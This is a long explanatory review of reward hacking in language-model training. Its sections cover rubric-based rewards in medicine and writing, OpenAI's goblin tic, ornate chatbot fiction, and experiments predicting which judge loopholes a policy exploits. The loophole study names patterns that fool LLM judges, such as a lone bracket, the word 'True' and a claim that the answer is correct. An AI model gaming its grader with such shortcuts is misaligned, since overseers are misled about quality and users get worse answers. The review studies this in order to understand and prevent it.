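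On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with about half the criteria dropped averaged 30.1% from a stronger judge late in training, compared with 28.2% without dropout. On science questions, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%. Most of the benefit came from a slower decline. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The science run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have beaten the later average with dropout by about ten points.

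Near-duplicate criteria make the method less effective, because when one is removed, the other still rewards the same thing. If each of two duplicates has a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only 25% of the time. Keeping or removing them together raises that to 50%, and in the 8-billion-parameter runs this added a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the one repeated setting gave inconsistent results. With a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, one dropout run averaged 26.2% and another 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The gain in science at 8 billion parameters is large enough to take more seriously. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

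### Scoring criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the criteria but changes how their scores are combined. It first documents the damage from using a weighted sum. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on the detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on a separate set of physicians' criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

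The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the text meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the text contains. The effect on the two bus essays depends on the grouping:

| Method of scoring | Sound essay | Padded essay |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.58 |
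| Figures and consistency in one group, the rest in another | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same groups, but the second earns nothing if the main claim lacks support | 0.50 | 0 |
| Recommendation moved into the first group, no failure clause | 0 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the sound essay loses all credit for its argument because it lacks a closing recommendation. Joint scoring therefore works only if the criteria in a group depend on one another, which is plausible for the stages of an emergency consultation but less obvious for an essay, which can succeed in many ways.

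On the medical task, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage of the detailed criteria from 32.1 to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them raised appropriateness to 34.9. A much simpler method, in which the judge read the whole list and returned one score, raised it to 36.7, almost the same as ProRubric, although a single score loses some of the criterion-by-criterion detail that made rubrics attractive. Shortening the answers by 42% raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

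Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation was that rubrics omit important faults. That can be only part of the cause, because changing only how the same criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But every version remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can raise the total, and its answers ran to 9,800 characters against the untrained model's 3,000. Omission may well account for much of the remaining gap.

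### Revising the rubric

A reply can meet a criterion such as "considers the patient's location" by mentioning regional differences without asking anything. Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric would rewrite the criterion during training as "asks for the patient's location". After each stage of training, a language model reads some of the policy's recent answers and proposes clearer wording. MetaRubric adopts the new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers and a second check confirms that the requirement is the same. MetaRubric also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, but limits the increase so that a minor one can't outweigh an essential one.

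MetaRubric also changes the judging. The judge gives three scores for each criterion, and only the lowest counts: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Each prompt also has a second version with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age, so a stock answer should fail on at least one version.

On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after ordinary GRPO and 13.02 after training with MetaRubric. It scored 13.28 after training without MetaRubric on Dr. GRPO, the variant that corrects a length bias. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.34 with MetaRubric and 9.72 with Dr. GRPO. Each figure comes from one training run, so these small differences could be chance.

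The finished rubric was of little use by itself, since a new model trained on it from the start scored only 9.04. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the errors the policy was making at the time. If so, a developer can't simply reuse a finished rubric and has to keep watching the policy for new errors. Baldo and colleagues' penalties for a reward model, also written during training, rest on the same idea.

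Yang and colleagues try to find a rubric's weaknesses before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model repairs the rubric, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. Across nine test sets, judging with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated directly. The method can repair only the faults that the first model exposes and the judge confirms.

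### Rubrics for writing

Nearly all this evidence comes from medicine, science and general question answering. Wang and colleagues measured writing only after training on other tasks, and Yang and colleagues tested chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and safety. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models on writing requests, and the result was the opposite of what it found in medicine. Two LLM judges that saw no rubric almost never preferred the untrained model. Appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the ordinary weighted sum. On EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27.9 to 35.0 with a weighted sum and to 37.7 with ProRubric.

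The paper leaves the reason open. In writing, the easiest trick, naming an item without discussing it, earned no detectable reward, whereas in medicine it earned about a third as much as adding real substance. This difference may be part of the reason. A small model's stories may also be so thin at first that adding material improves them.

The result is good evidence that rubric training can improve a weak model's writing, at least as LLM judges rate it. It doesn't show that the improvement would continue in a longer run or occur with a stronger model, and no human readers took part. The judges also compared single answers, so they would have missed the kind of repetition that *Rubric Curriculum RL* found after training on story rubrics.

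Rubrics are easier to fix than reward models. A developer who finds the "ligament laxity" criterion can delete it at once, whereas Baldo and colleagues couldn't fully remove known faults by retraining their reward model. But explicit criteria also give the policy a set of features it can produce without writing well. It can learn these features without seeing the rubric, because they earn points thousands of times, and a generic criterion such as "well-organized" gives points on every prompt that includes it.

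For a story, the criteria that a judge can check most reliably tend to concern outward form. A judge can easily verify whether the last paragraph returns to an image from the first. In a story about a woman who kept a library book for forty years, a better criterion might be whether her brother's note changes how we understand her, but to apply it the judge must follow the story and not infer a meaning that the text doesn't support.

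## Has this happened in released chatbots?

Unlike researchers who run their own training experiments, people who use a commercial chatbot can't see the scores its texts received in training. They can count its habits but can rarely tell whether a reward produced them. OpenAI has traced one habit of ChatGPT to a particular reward and published its findings. The cause of a better-known habit, the ornate "literary" manner that several chatbots share, has only been inferred so far.

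### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming to OpenAI at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures even more often, and OpenAI investigated again.

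Most of the goblins came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

and 26.7 / 0.342 is about 78. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

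That concentration does not prove that a reward was responsible. Choosing Nerdy also gave the model a hidden instruction to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", and a model might follow that instruction by writing about goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. OpenAI accepts that the instruction explains part of the pattern.

The stronger evidence comes from the training scores. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

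The comparison was between whole answers, and an answer that mentioned a goblin was probably more playful in other ways too. The reward may have favored playfulness, as OpenAI intended, rather than goblins themselves. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the same answer would settle the question. The distinction may not matter much for how the habit spread, because a method such as GRPO would make a goblin that only accompanies a good joke more probable along with the joke.

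### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet goblins also became more common without it. Staff tracked both conditions over training and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblin mentions had risen from 3 to 9 per 100 Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 4 to 12 per 10,000 ordinary answers. Goblins would still be rare in ordinary conversations, but ChatGPT handles so many that people would notice. The same network writes the answers in both conditions, and nothing in reinforcement learning limits what it learns to the rewarded condition.

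OpenAI also describes a slower way for a tic to spread, through the training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on its own earlier answers. If some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, the next round of fine-tuning teaches it as part of a good answer, and the model produces it more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

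In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 had. Either the reward or the fine-tuning examples could have caused this, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effects.

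For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that suppresses the habit without changing the network that learned it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for cases where the creature is plainly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction and restore the habit.

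All of this comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can repeat its audit. OpenAI does not say how many datasets the audit covered, how large the scoring advantage was, or whether a reward model or an LLM judge produced the scores. Still, three of its observations are consistent with each other: the reward favoured the words, their use rose during training, and they were highly concentrated where the reward applied.

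The goblin case is good evidence that training rewarded a tic, but it doesn't show that quality fell. OpenAI reports no comparison in which readers preferred answers from before the goblins appeared, and it calls a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether the case meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The irritation came from repetition across answers, which a grader that sees only one answer at a time cannot detect.

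The goblins were also unusually easy to detect, because "goblin" is a rare word with few synonyms and a simple count reveals the change. A similar reward for a certain rhythm, or for ending on a wistful thought, could have changed the prose more and left no obvious word to search for.

### An ornate manner that several models share

In 2025 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an essay on the fiction written by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, retells the essay's argument with examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model trained for fiction. OpenAI never released that model, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one of the model's stories in March 2025.

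Nostalgebraist objects to flashy phrases that impress a reader at first sight, which he calls "eyeball kicks", a term he took from the poet Allen Ginsberg. In one of R1's stories, a woman finds her shadow "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke". In another, a man's laughter spills from a broken jar and lies on the floor "like liquid amber". The OpenAI model's narrator introduces "absence and latency like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens".

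Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, catalogued the devices and found many in more than one model. A typical phrase joins something abstract to something one can see or touch, as the "cathedral of unspoken afternoons" does in the ornate library story. The images come from a stock of twenty or thirty, including shadows, echoes, heartbeats and rivers. Sentences deny one thing to assert another. According to the catalogue, asking R1 for a different story doesn't help much, because the next one reuses the same material.

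Alexander summarises nostalgebraist as saying that the prose suffers partly from too much effort. A good image needs plain sentences around it, and these stories have hardly any. Alexander guesses that people with little training rated the models' stories, and that the models learned a few simple tricks that such readers like. These tricks require only a stock of resonant nouns and a formula for joining them.

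Alexander offers no training records and says only that both models were "likely" trained on human ratings. He also thinks limited capacity pushed them towards tricks, and calls R1 small even for early 2025. That is a strange description of a model with 671 billion parameters, although R1 uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes a final stage of training in which learned reward models scored answers to general requests, but it doesn't show which devices in fiction they scored highly.

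In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Christoph Heilig argued that its literary prose often made no sense because training had optimised it for the approval of other language models, whether or not human readers could follow it. In his own experiments, GPT models gave high marks to literary-sounding nonsense, which shows that an AI judge can have the preference his hypothesis assumes. The Star reports that he also believes the effect can pass from one generation of models to the next, because companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work.

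The weakest step in this argument is the inference that the judge's preference for this style caused the writer's habit. OpenAI has not said that a GPT judge scored fiction in GPT-5's training. A model that had picked up the style from any other source might both write that way and rate such writing highly, since the same network does both. The ratings would then reflect the habit without showing what caused it.

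### Could something else have produced it?

People wrote like this before chatbots did. Alexander quotes a Kenyan essayist who says that ChatGPT writes like him, or like the millions of pupils drilled at school in a formal, impressive style. Ghosal (2026), in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, argues that readers now mistake features of postcolonial melodrama for signs of AI, and that this mistake reflects a cultural bias. If the style is common in the text that models learn from, pretraining may be enough to explain it. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, make the related point that a model trained to predict the next token will tend towards conventional phrasing and broad, familiar emotions, because those are frequent in its data.

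Pretraining can supply the devices, but it explains less well why the models use them so much more than people do. A model that simply matched human fiction would produce striking metaphors about as often as human authors do, so something else seems to raise the rate.

The prompt could be causing chatbots to produce the form of a genre in place of its quality. The prompt for Altman's sample story asked for a metafictional literary story about AI and grief, and a model asked for "literary" writing may supply its most obvious markers. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) blames such requests for the endless hushes and hums in machine fiction, because a model asked for subtlety writes about quiet things instead of writing subtly. The article also claims that asking ChatGPT for something "sophisticated" turns its familiar contrasts into strings of denials that end in a florid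 metaphor.

In an informal trial from 2025, a user gave GPT-4.5 five published pieces of flash fiction as examples and had it plan before writing. The result was about grief, as machine fiction often is, but most of the five pieces were also about death or grief, so it is hard to rule out the prompt as the cause. When he told the model to avoid the subject, it proposed a story about a car-park attendant who arranges romances by choosing where people park. The subject changed easily, but it is harder to tell from one session whether the style would have changed too.

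*Dark & Stormy* (2025) has some firmer evidence on imitation. It studies the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, in which people compete to write the worst possible opening sentence for a novel. Models including GPT-4.1 used simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia more heavily in their entries than the human contestants did. A preference for good metaphors cannot fully explain this, because the contest rewards bad ones. The models may have been exaggerating the genre's most visible features. But they had all been through the usual later stages of training, so the overuse could also be a habit they learned there and repeat in any creative writing.

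Another possible cause is fine-tuning on text from other models. The goblins show that this can pass a tic from one model to a later one, and it could also pass a tic between companies if one trains on text from another's chatbot. R1 and the OpenAI fiction model would then resemble each other because they learned from shared examples, without graders having rewarded the same manner in both. Their resemblance is therefore weaker evidence of a common fault in rewards than it first appears. But if the text originally came from a model that had learned the manner from a reward, the reward would still be the indirect cause.

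Human annotators may also favour familiar answers, regardless of merit. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the reason preference training makes answers less varied. If familiarity adds α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability to its score, then under the reweighting formula the optimal policy raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales. The larger α/β is, the more strongly the policy favours answers that were already likely.

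Suppose a story about grief can be built around any one of five equally good images, and a shadow has a probability of 40% while the other four have 15% each. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the shadow's share rises to 64%. If α is three times β, the share rises to 93%. This can happen even if no annotator thinks the shadow is the better image. It would explain the small stock of nouns in the catalogue well. It is a weaker explanation for phrases such as "the taste of sorrow's arithmetic" (an invented example), which combine familiar parts in strange ways.

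Typicality bias is an alternative to Heilig's explanation, since it attributes the problem to people's preference for familiar text, while he attributes it to AI judges. It is still compatible with reward hacking, because familiarity can raise a story's score without improving the story.

Training can remove variety even without any preference for familiar text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked to pick at random from equally likely options returned the same one in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. The choices it studied were simple, but writing a story also involves many small choices among roughly equal options, such as a name or an opening image.

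In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user on OpenAI's forum blames GPT-5's "light nonsense" on a high sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The user says that a related model, GPT-5-chat, mostly stops producing it at a temperature of zero, but this comparison changes the model as well as the temperature, so either could be responsible. A high temperature might explain an incoherent metaphor, but it ought to make stories more varied, and the usual complaint is that they are all alike. Users also couldn't easily restore variety by raising the temperature, because in the random-choice tests the favoured option was sometimes ahead by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 halves a 14-nat lead, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

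### Evidence that would separate the causes

These explanations make different predictions, and several could be partly right at once.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A model fresh from pretraining uses the devices just as often when it continues a published story |
| Fine-tuning on other models' text | The devices jump after fine-tuning, and filtering the examples prevents it |
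| Annotators' taste | Readers choose the ornate version in blind pairs, and preference training spreads the devices |
| AI judges | Judges choose the ornate version where readers do not, and a different judge produces a different manner |
| Requests for "literature" | The devices become rare when the prompt asks for a plain story |
| Sampling temperature | The same model writes less nonsense at a lower setting |

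Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran two of these tests on the vocabulary of scientific abstracts. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. One version, Base, had only been pretrained, while the other, Instruct, had also been through fine-tuning and preference training. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and Base 0.6 times, though the exact ratio means little because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole Base sample. Of 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves, so pretraining alone evidently didn't cause that overuse.

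In the other test, Juzek and Ward examined whether people like such words. They had Instruct write many versions of each abstract and picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that used many of the overused words and one that used few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire annotators, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. The participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

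The preference exists, but it is slight. It corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.096, and with β at 0.1 the reweighting formula would multiply the odds of such an abstract by only 2.6. That looks too small to explain why "nuanced" became dozens of times as common. Perhaps the developer's annotators had stronger preferences than these participants, or the penalty was weaker. Instruction tuning may also have contributed. Juzek and Ward set it aside because nobody had linked it to the overuse of words, but the study of random choices suggests that it can narrow a model's output considerably.

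The same design would work for fiction. Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a good candidate for future work, since its developers have published versions from before and after the later training. Someone could give each version the same hundred story prompts, count the phrases that join an abstract noun to a physical object, and see at which stage the count jumps. For a commercial chatbot, the most direct evidence would be an audit like OpenAI's that counted metaphors instead of goblins, but only the developer has the scores needed to do it.

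### If readers like it, has anything gone wrong?

A company might reply that its reward worked as intended, because the goal was to write stories that people enjoy, people do enjoy them, and the critics have different tastes.

Klinge and colleagues have the most relevant data. They took ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction website. GPT-4o reduced each to a one-sentence premise and then wrote a new story from it. In the main study, 101 people read pairs of stories without knowing where they came from, and said which was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. Participants enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of the ratings.

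The philosopher Tomas Kulka describes kitsch as having a subject that reliably triggers a stock emotion, presenting it in a conventional and instantly recognisable way, and adding little to what the audience already associates with it. In a pilot study, readers split almost evenly on which stories were kitschier because they meant different things by the word, so each participant in the main study first chose one of four definitions.

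| Reader's definition of kitsch | Called the machine's story kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more, if they called the human one kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more, if they called it kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The first two definitions are close to Kulka's. Readers who used them usually found the machine's story kitschier, and those who found it kitschier tended to enjoy it more. Klinge and colleagues conclude that enjoyment is the wrong measure of artistic value. They connect the result to research on processing fluency, which finds that people tend to like what they can take in easily. They describe preference training as a machine for mass appeal.

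The third row does not fit that conclusion well. Readers who took "kitsch" to mean bad art applied the word to the human story in about 68% of their ratings. These ratings are the study's closest measure of quality, and they favour the machine. The other results show that readers noticed how sentimental and accessible the machine's stories were. Klinge and colleagues draw on the philosophy of art, rather than these results, to judge that those traits make the stories worse.

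The method may also have made the machine's stories more sentimental. In one of the human originals, a man drinks on a park bench and then screams his missing daughter's name in a playground while other parents hurry their children away. The original leaves the reader to infer the emotions, but GPT-4o's premise for it names them as "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss". The story GPT-4o wrote from that premise ends with a faint resolve to honour the dead child.

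That story is also written in smooth prose, without the puzzling combinations of images in R1's fiction. Fluency is unlikely to explain why anyone would enjoy a shadow made of smoke or a jar of laughter, which take some effort to picture. The 67% figure is evidence that readers like GPT-4o's sentimental stories, but it doesn't show whether they would like the ornate style. Ten pairs from one model are also too few to establish that readers like sentimental stories from chatbots in general.

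The argument that the reward hasn't been hacked because readers enjoy the stories therefore holds only if the goal is a story that an ordinary reader enjoys once. Developers usually want more than that, because people come back to a chatbot. Alexander sees little wrong with some of R1's phrases on their own, but says they become grating when one turns up every three sentences. Alexander builds on this to argue that bad taste is the overuse of tricks that reliably delight an unsophisticated audience. Klinge and colleagues asked about one pair at a time, so their study doesn't show whether readers would still enjoy a stock phrase the tenth time they saw it.

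### Suspected stories and literary juries

Experienced readers can also like this style. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Short Story Prize named "The Serpent in the Grove" a regional winner, ahead of 7,806 other entries. In New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), Nabeel Qureshi says he recognised GPT's style within a few sentences. He cites the story's contrasts, its humming, and similes such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", and compares it with the story Altman posted. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, classified the whole story as machine-written. The shortlisted writers all said they had used no AI, and the foundation behind the prize accepted this. The magazine's other article on the affair also expresses suspicion, but describes some of the sentences as too opaque for a chatbot, whose grammar is usually tidy.

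The jury did not share these doubts about the writing. UnHerd's *Invasion of the literary bots* (2026) quotes the jury's chair, the novelist Louise Doughty, on the winners' "immense confidence of tone". In *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, Michel (2026) leans towards thinking that a machine wrote the story, but he points out that people also write incoherent metaphors and is more puzzled that the story won a prize.

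Outsiders can't determine whether a model or a person wrote the story, but expert judges admired its ornate prose either way. The taste for such prose therefore extends beyond the untrained raters whom Alexander blames, so a developer who replaced them with novelists might not get rid of the problem. However, one winner chosen from thousands of entries is weak evidence of how common the taste is.

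A second dispute followed in October 2026, over the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* picks out lines such as "Not broken, just learning how to live differently" and reports that Pangram classified the story as AI-generated. The author's agency maintains that the work is his own, and the organisers have opened an investigation. Pangram rated all 25 earlier winners of the prize, and an earlier story by the same author, as entirely human-written. This is some evidence that Pangram does not simply mistake African fiction for AI writing. It is weaker evidence against Ghosal's argument, which concerns the features that readers treat as signs of AI, because a detector may rely on quite different features.

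Neither dispute is evidence of how the newest models write. Even if a chatbot helped write one of these stories, nobody has established which chatbot it was or what the entrant asked for, and the model may already have been a year or two old.

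## When does a model find the shortcut, and when does it not?

A policy may never exploit a weakness in its grader. When Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for phrases of blessing, the phrases soon began to dominate a model's medical answers, but a model trained to follow instructions never learned to exploit the same bonus. Both runs used the same judge and the same size of bonus, so the difference must come from the task or from how the policy approached it.

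In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, before training, which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They used mathematics problems, where exploitation is easy to detect because an answer that consists of a single bracket is wrong even if the judge accepts it.

### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start of training:

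exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them show one pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, that pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A second pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge accepts the other at a higher rate.

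The policy in the experiment was a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Seven open models, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, judged its answers by comparing them with the correct ones. The team chose 14 patterns known to fool such judges, including a lone "{", the word "True" and the claim "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."

Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the patterns unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. They replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers with each pattern, then fine-tuned the policy on the result. They rotated these percentages across three starting versions of the policy, so that a pattern was common in one version and rare in another. They then measured how often each version wrote each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, and recorded the exposures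 before training.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. In 12 of them, the policy exploited at least one pattern. The 14 patterns together had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is unrealistic, so the team also ran six tests with only two planted patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different results.

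| Prediction of the first pattern exploited | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in the 6 two-pattern runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Highest acceptance rate | 6 | 2 |
| Most common in the policy's answers | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the winning pattern was neither the most common nor the one the judge accepted most often. The 12 runs all started from the same three versions of the policy, so they are not independent tests. The acceptance rate is also more informative than it appears from the table. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, we can compare each pattern the policy exploited with each one it did not. The exploited pattern had the higher acceptance rate in about 94% of these comparisons and the higher exposure in 97%.

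Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin, since a pattern that earns rewards twice as fast should take over in about half the time. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted predicts that the model would begin exploiting the two invented patterns at about steps 89 and 119 if each had no competition, though the timing in a real run could differ by nearly a factor of two.

The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the rival had replaced the winner by step 300, and in each case the judge accepted the rival more often. Once a pattern with a 60% acceptance rate fills almost every answer, the mean reward of a group is about 0.6. If the policy still occasionally writes a pattern that passes 90% of the time, that pattern scores above the mean. In two runs, the team blocked the pattern that had originally won and trained again. The policy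 then exploited a different pattern, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never occurred on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both, but an accepted answer has more influence on training when the rest of its group fails. With eight answers per group and a reward of 1 or 0, the advantage of an accepted answer is

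advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The formula divides the answer's distance above the mean, 1 − q, by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six in eight, the advantage is only about 0.5. On a hard problem, a lone bracket may be the only answer that passes, and the update pushes the policy strongly towards it. On an easy problem, the bracket shares the credit with several correct solutions.

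A pattern also has to pass more often than the policy's ordinary answers. One that passes 60% of the time has an advantage on hard problems, where ordinary answers might pass 20% of the time, but a slight disadvantage on easy problems, where ordinary answers might pass 65%. This explains why some patterns with high exposure did not spread on the easy problems.

Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would reduce the contrast but not eliminate it, since the two advantages in the example would be 0.88 and 0.25. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result.

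### What carries over to writing

Lyu and colleagues studied one small model on mathematics, with patterns they had planted themselves. Nobody has measured the exposure of a stylistic device, trained a policy to write stories, and checked whether the device came to dominate them. Applying the findings to prose is therefore an argument by analogy.

The basic requirement should still hold, because training can reinforce a kind of opening only if the policy sometimes writes it and the grader favours it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, naming an item without discussing it earned no detectable reward on writing tasks, so training had almost nothing to reinforce, however often the policy tried it.

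Stylistic devices also don't need to be planted. If 5% of a policy's stories open with rain, a step of 256 stories contains about 13 such openings, which is enough for training to reinforce even a small preference in the grader. The blessings that never took hold are consistent with this. The model could write them easily when asked, but Wang and colleagues suspect that they were too rare in its answers to instructions for the model to find the bonus during training. They did not test this by making blessings more common.

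Two features of the mathematics experiment do not carry over to stories. First, the mathematical shortcuts exclude each other, since an answer that is only a bracket cannot also be the word "True". Several literary devices could spread together, because one story can open with rain, compare a shadow to a serpent and end on a hush. Second, a story grader usually gives a score on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting, so there is no simple equivalent of a hard problem. The closest might be a request that the policy handles badly, such as a detective story whose clues must be consistent. If every attempt in a group has a faulty plot, the most ornate one could plausibly get the best score, though this is untested.

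### A grader weaker than the policy

Developers may have to train new models with older, less capable ones as judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation at Google DeepMind. In the baseline runs, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. At first the model was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, but it soon overtook it. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

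The cause could be that the judge was weak in itself or that the policy had become more capable than the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges of various sizes on school arithmetic. The judges did not see the correct answers. The table shows some results for the smaller policy, with each judge's threshold set so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

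| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |

Larger judges in the Qwen family resisted hacking better, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. The judge's size relative to the policy explained less than its own size did. The 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger one. If greater relative size protected the judge, hacking should have begun no sooner in the first pair, but it began about 2.6 times sooner. The study has only 12 combinations of policy and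 judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one of its judges was smaller than the policy.

The answers that passed were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A flawed solution like this resembles an ornate story more than a lone bracket does, because it looks like real work.

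A larger judge is not always more reliable. Zhao and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter judge accepted empty answers far more often than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. For creative writing, however, Wang cites an experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, who varied the sizes of both the policy and the grader and found that the grader's size mattered most, even when the grader was far larger than the policy. A conference rejected that paper, and the finding needs confirmation.

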